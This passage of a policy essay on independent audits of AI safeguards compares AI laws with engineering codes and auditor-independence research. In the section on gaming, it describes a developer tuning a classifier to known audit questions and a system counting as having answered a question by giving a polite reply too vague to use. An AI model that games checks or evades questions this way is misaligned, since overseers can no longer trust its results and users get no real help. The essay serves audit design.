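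| Illinois SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Every year from 2028 | Apparently its own framework |
| White House accord, signed September 2026 | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027 |

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

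The White House accord is voluntary. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). So the companies will have to choose their auditors up to a month before the standards are due.

None of these measures seems to set a common limit for missed harms or false refusals. An audit against a developer's own framework can detect that the developer missed its target, but not that the target was too lax. Suppose one developer promises to let through at most 1 harmful request in 20 and achieves 1 in 25, while another promises 1 in 1,000 and achieves 1 in 900. The first passes and the second fails, even though the first lets through harmful requests at 36 times the rate of the second.

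The White House standards could give auditors their first shared criteria, depending on what they contain. In financial auditing, "internal controls" are procedures such as requiring two people to approve a payment. Standards for procedures like these would resemble the checking levels in EN 1990 more than its reliability targets. They would still be worth having, because procedures catch gross errors, which cause most structural failures. But a Prüfingenieur also has a code with load factors and strengths to check a design against. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus on managing these risks, and say that emerging practices often depart from established risk management. An AI auditor may therefore be able to confirm that a developer followed its procedures, but not that the procedures were good enough.

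As a modest first step, a regulator could specify the test and require every developer to publish its result, without setting a pass mark. After a few years, the results would form a series like the one the American calibrators had in 1979, which a committee could use to choose a limit.

### Gaming, paid auditors and secret attacks

When a company's permission to release a model depends on a number, its staff will try to improve that number. They may train the classifier on the audit questions or close copies of them. The auditor can detect this by keeping some questions secret and replacing them after each audit. Suppose a safeguard misses 2 of 200 old questions and 12 of 200 new ones of similar difficulty. If the true miss rates were equal, two or fewer of the 14 misses would fall on the old questions only about 0.6 percent of the time. The developer has very probably tuned the system to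 the old set, and the auditor should report the 6 percent miss rate from the new set.

A system can also meet a limit on false refusals by replying politely with something too vague to use, since the exchange then counts as answered. Auditors should grade whether the answer would have helped a legitimate user, and record separately any question that the system sent to a weaker model. Construction inspectors face a similar problem. A contractor who knows which batch of concrete they will test can take more care with it, so inspectors choose batches at random and, if they have doubts, drill samples from the finished structure.

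Auditors who depend on the developer for their next contract have a reason to be lenient. Good experimental evidence of this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In a two-year trial, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Their 2013 paper reports that these auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and that the factories reduced their pollution. Measuring factory emissions is simpler than judging a jailbreak, but regulators could copy the arrangement directly. A public body would keep a list of qualified auditors, assign them, set the fee and have a second team repeat part of each audit.

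If the law made AI developers liable for attacks that their models helped with, insurers covering that liability would also have an independent interest in accurate audits. Insurers put pressure on tunnel builders after a series of collapses, including those at Heathrow and on the Munich metro. In 2003 the British Tunnelling Society and construction insurers introduced a joint code of practice for managing risk. *Revised Comparison of Tunnel Collapse Frequencies and Tunnel Failure Probabilities* describes a consensus in the market that the code made tunnelling safer, and the collapse data seem to support this. However, the paper acknowledges that the earlier peak in collapses may have been a statistical anomaly, in which case they would have become rarer anyway.

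The third difficulty is that the best evidence about a safeguard is a list of ways to defeat it. A developer can't publish working jailbreaks, but if it publishes only a pass rate, nobody can check the result. Auditors could visit the developer's premises to read the attacks, then publish the number of testers, their hours and budget, the number of successes, and how harmful the answers were. Before the audit, the developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of its attack log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Auditors could then confirm that nobody had since removed an embarrassing entry.

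Secrecy also stops other developers from learning about a weakness they may share. Structural engineers partly solve this by pooling failure reports. *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*, by Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, drew on such collections after several serious Dutch accidents, including the collapse of five balconies in Maastricht that killed two people. AI developers could send new jailbreaks confidentially to a public institute, which would test them on other companies' models and publish the general pattern once everyone had a fix. The institute should be separate from the regulator that issues fines, or companies will hesitate to report. Warnings also have to reach the people responsible for similar systems quickly. When the timber bridge at Tretten in Norway collapsed, the authorities closed 14 other timber bridges as a precaution.
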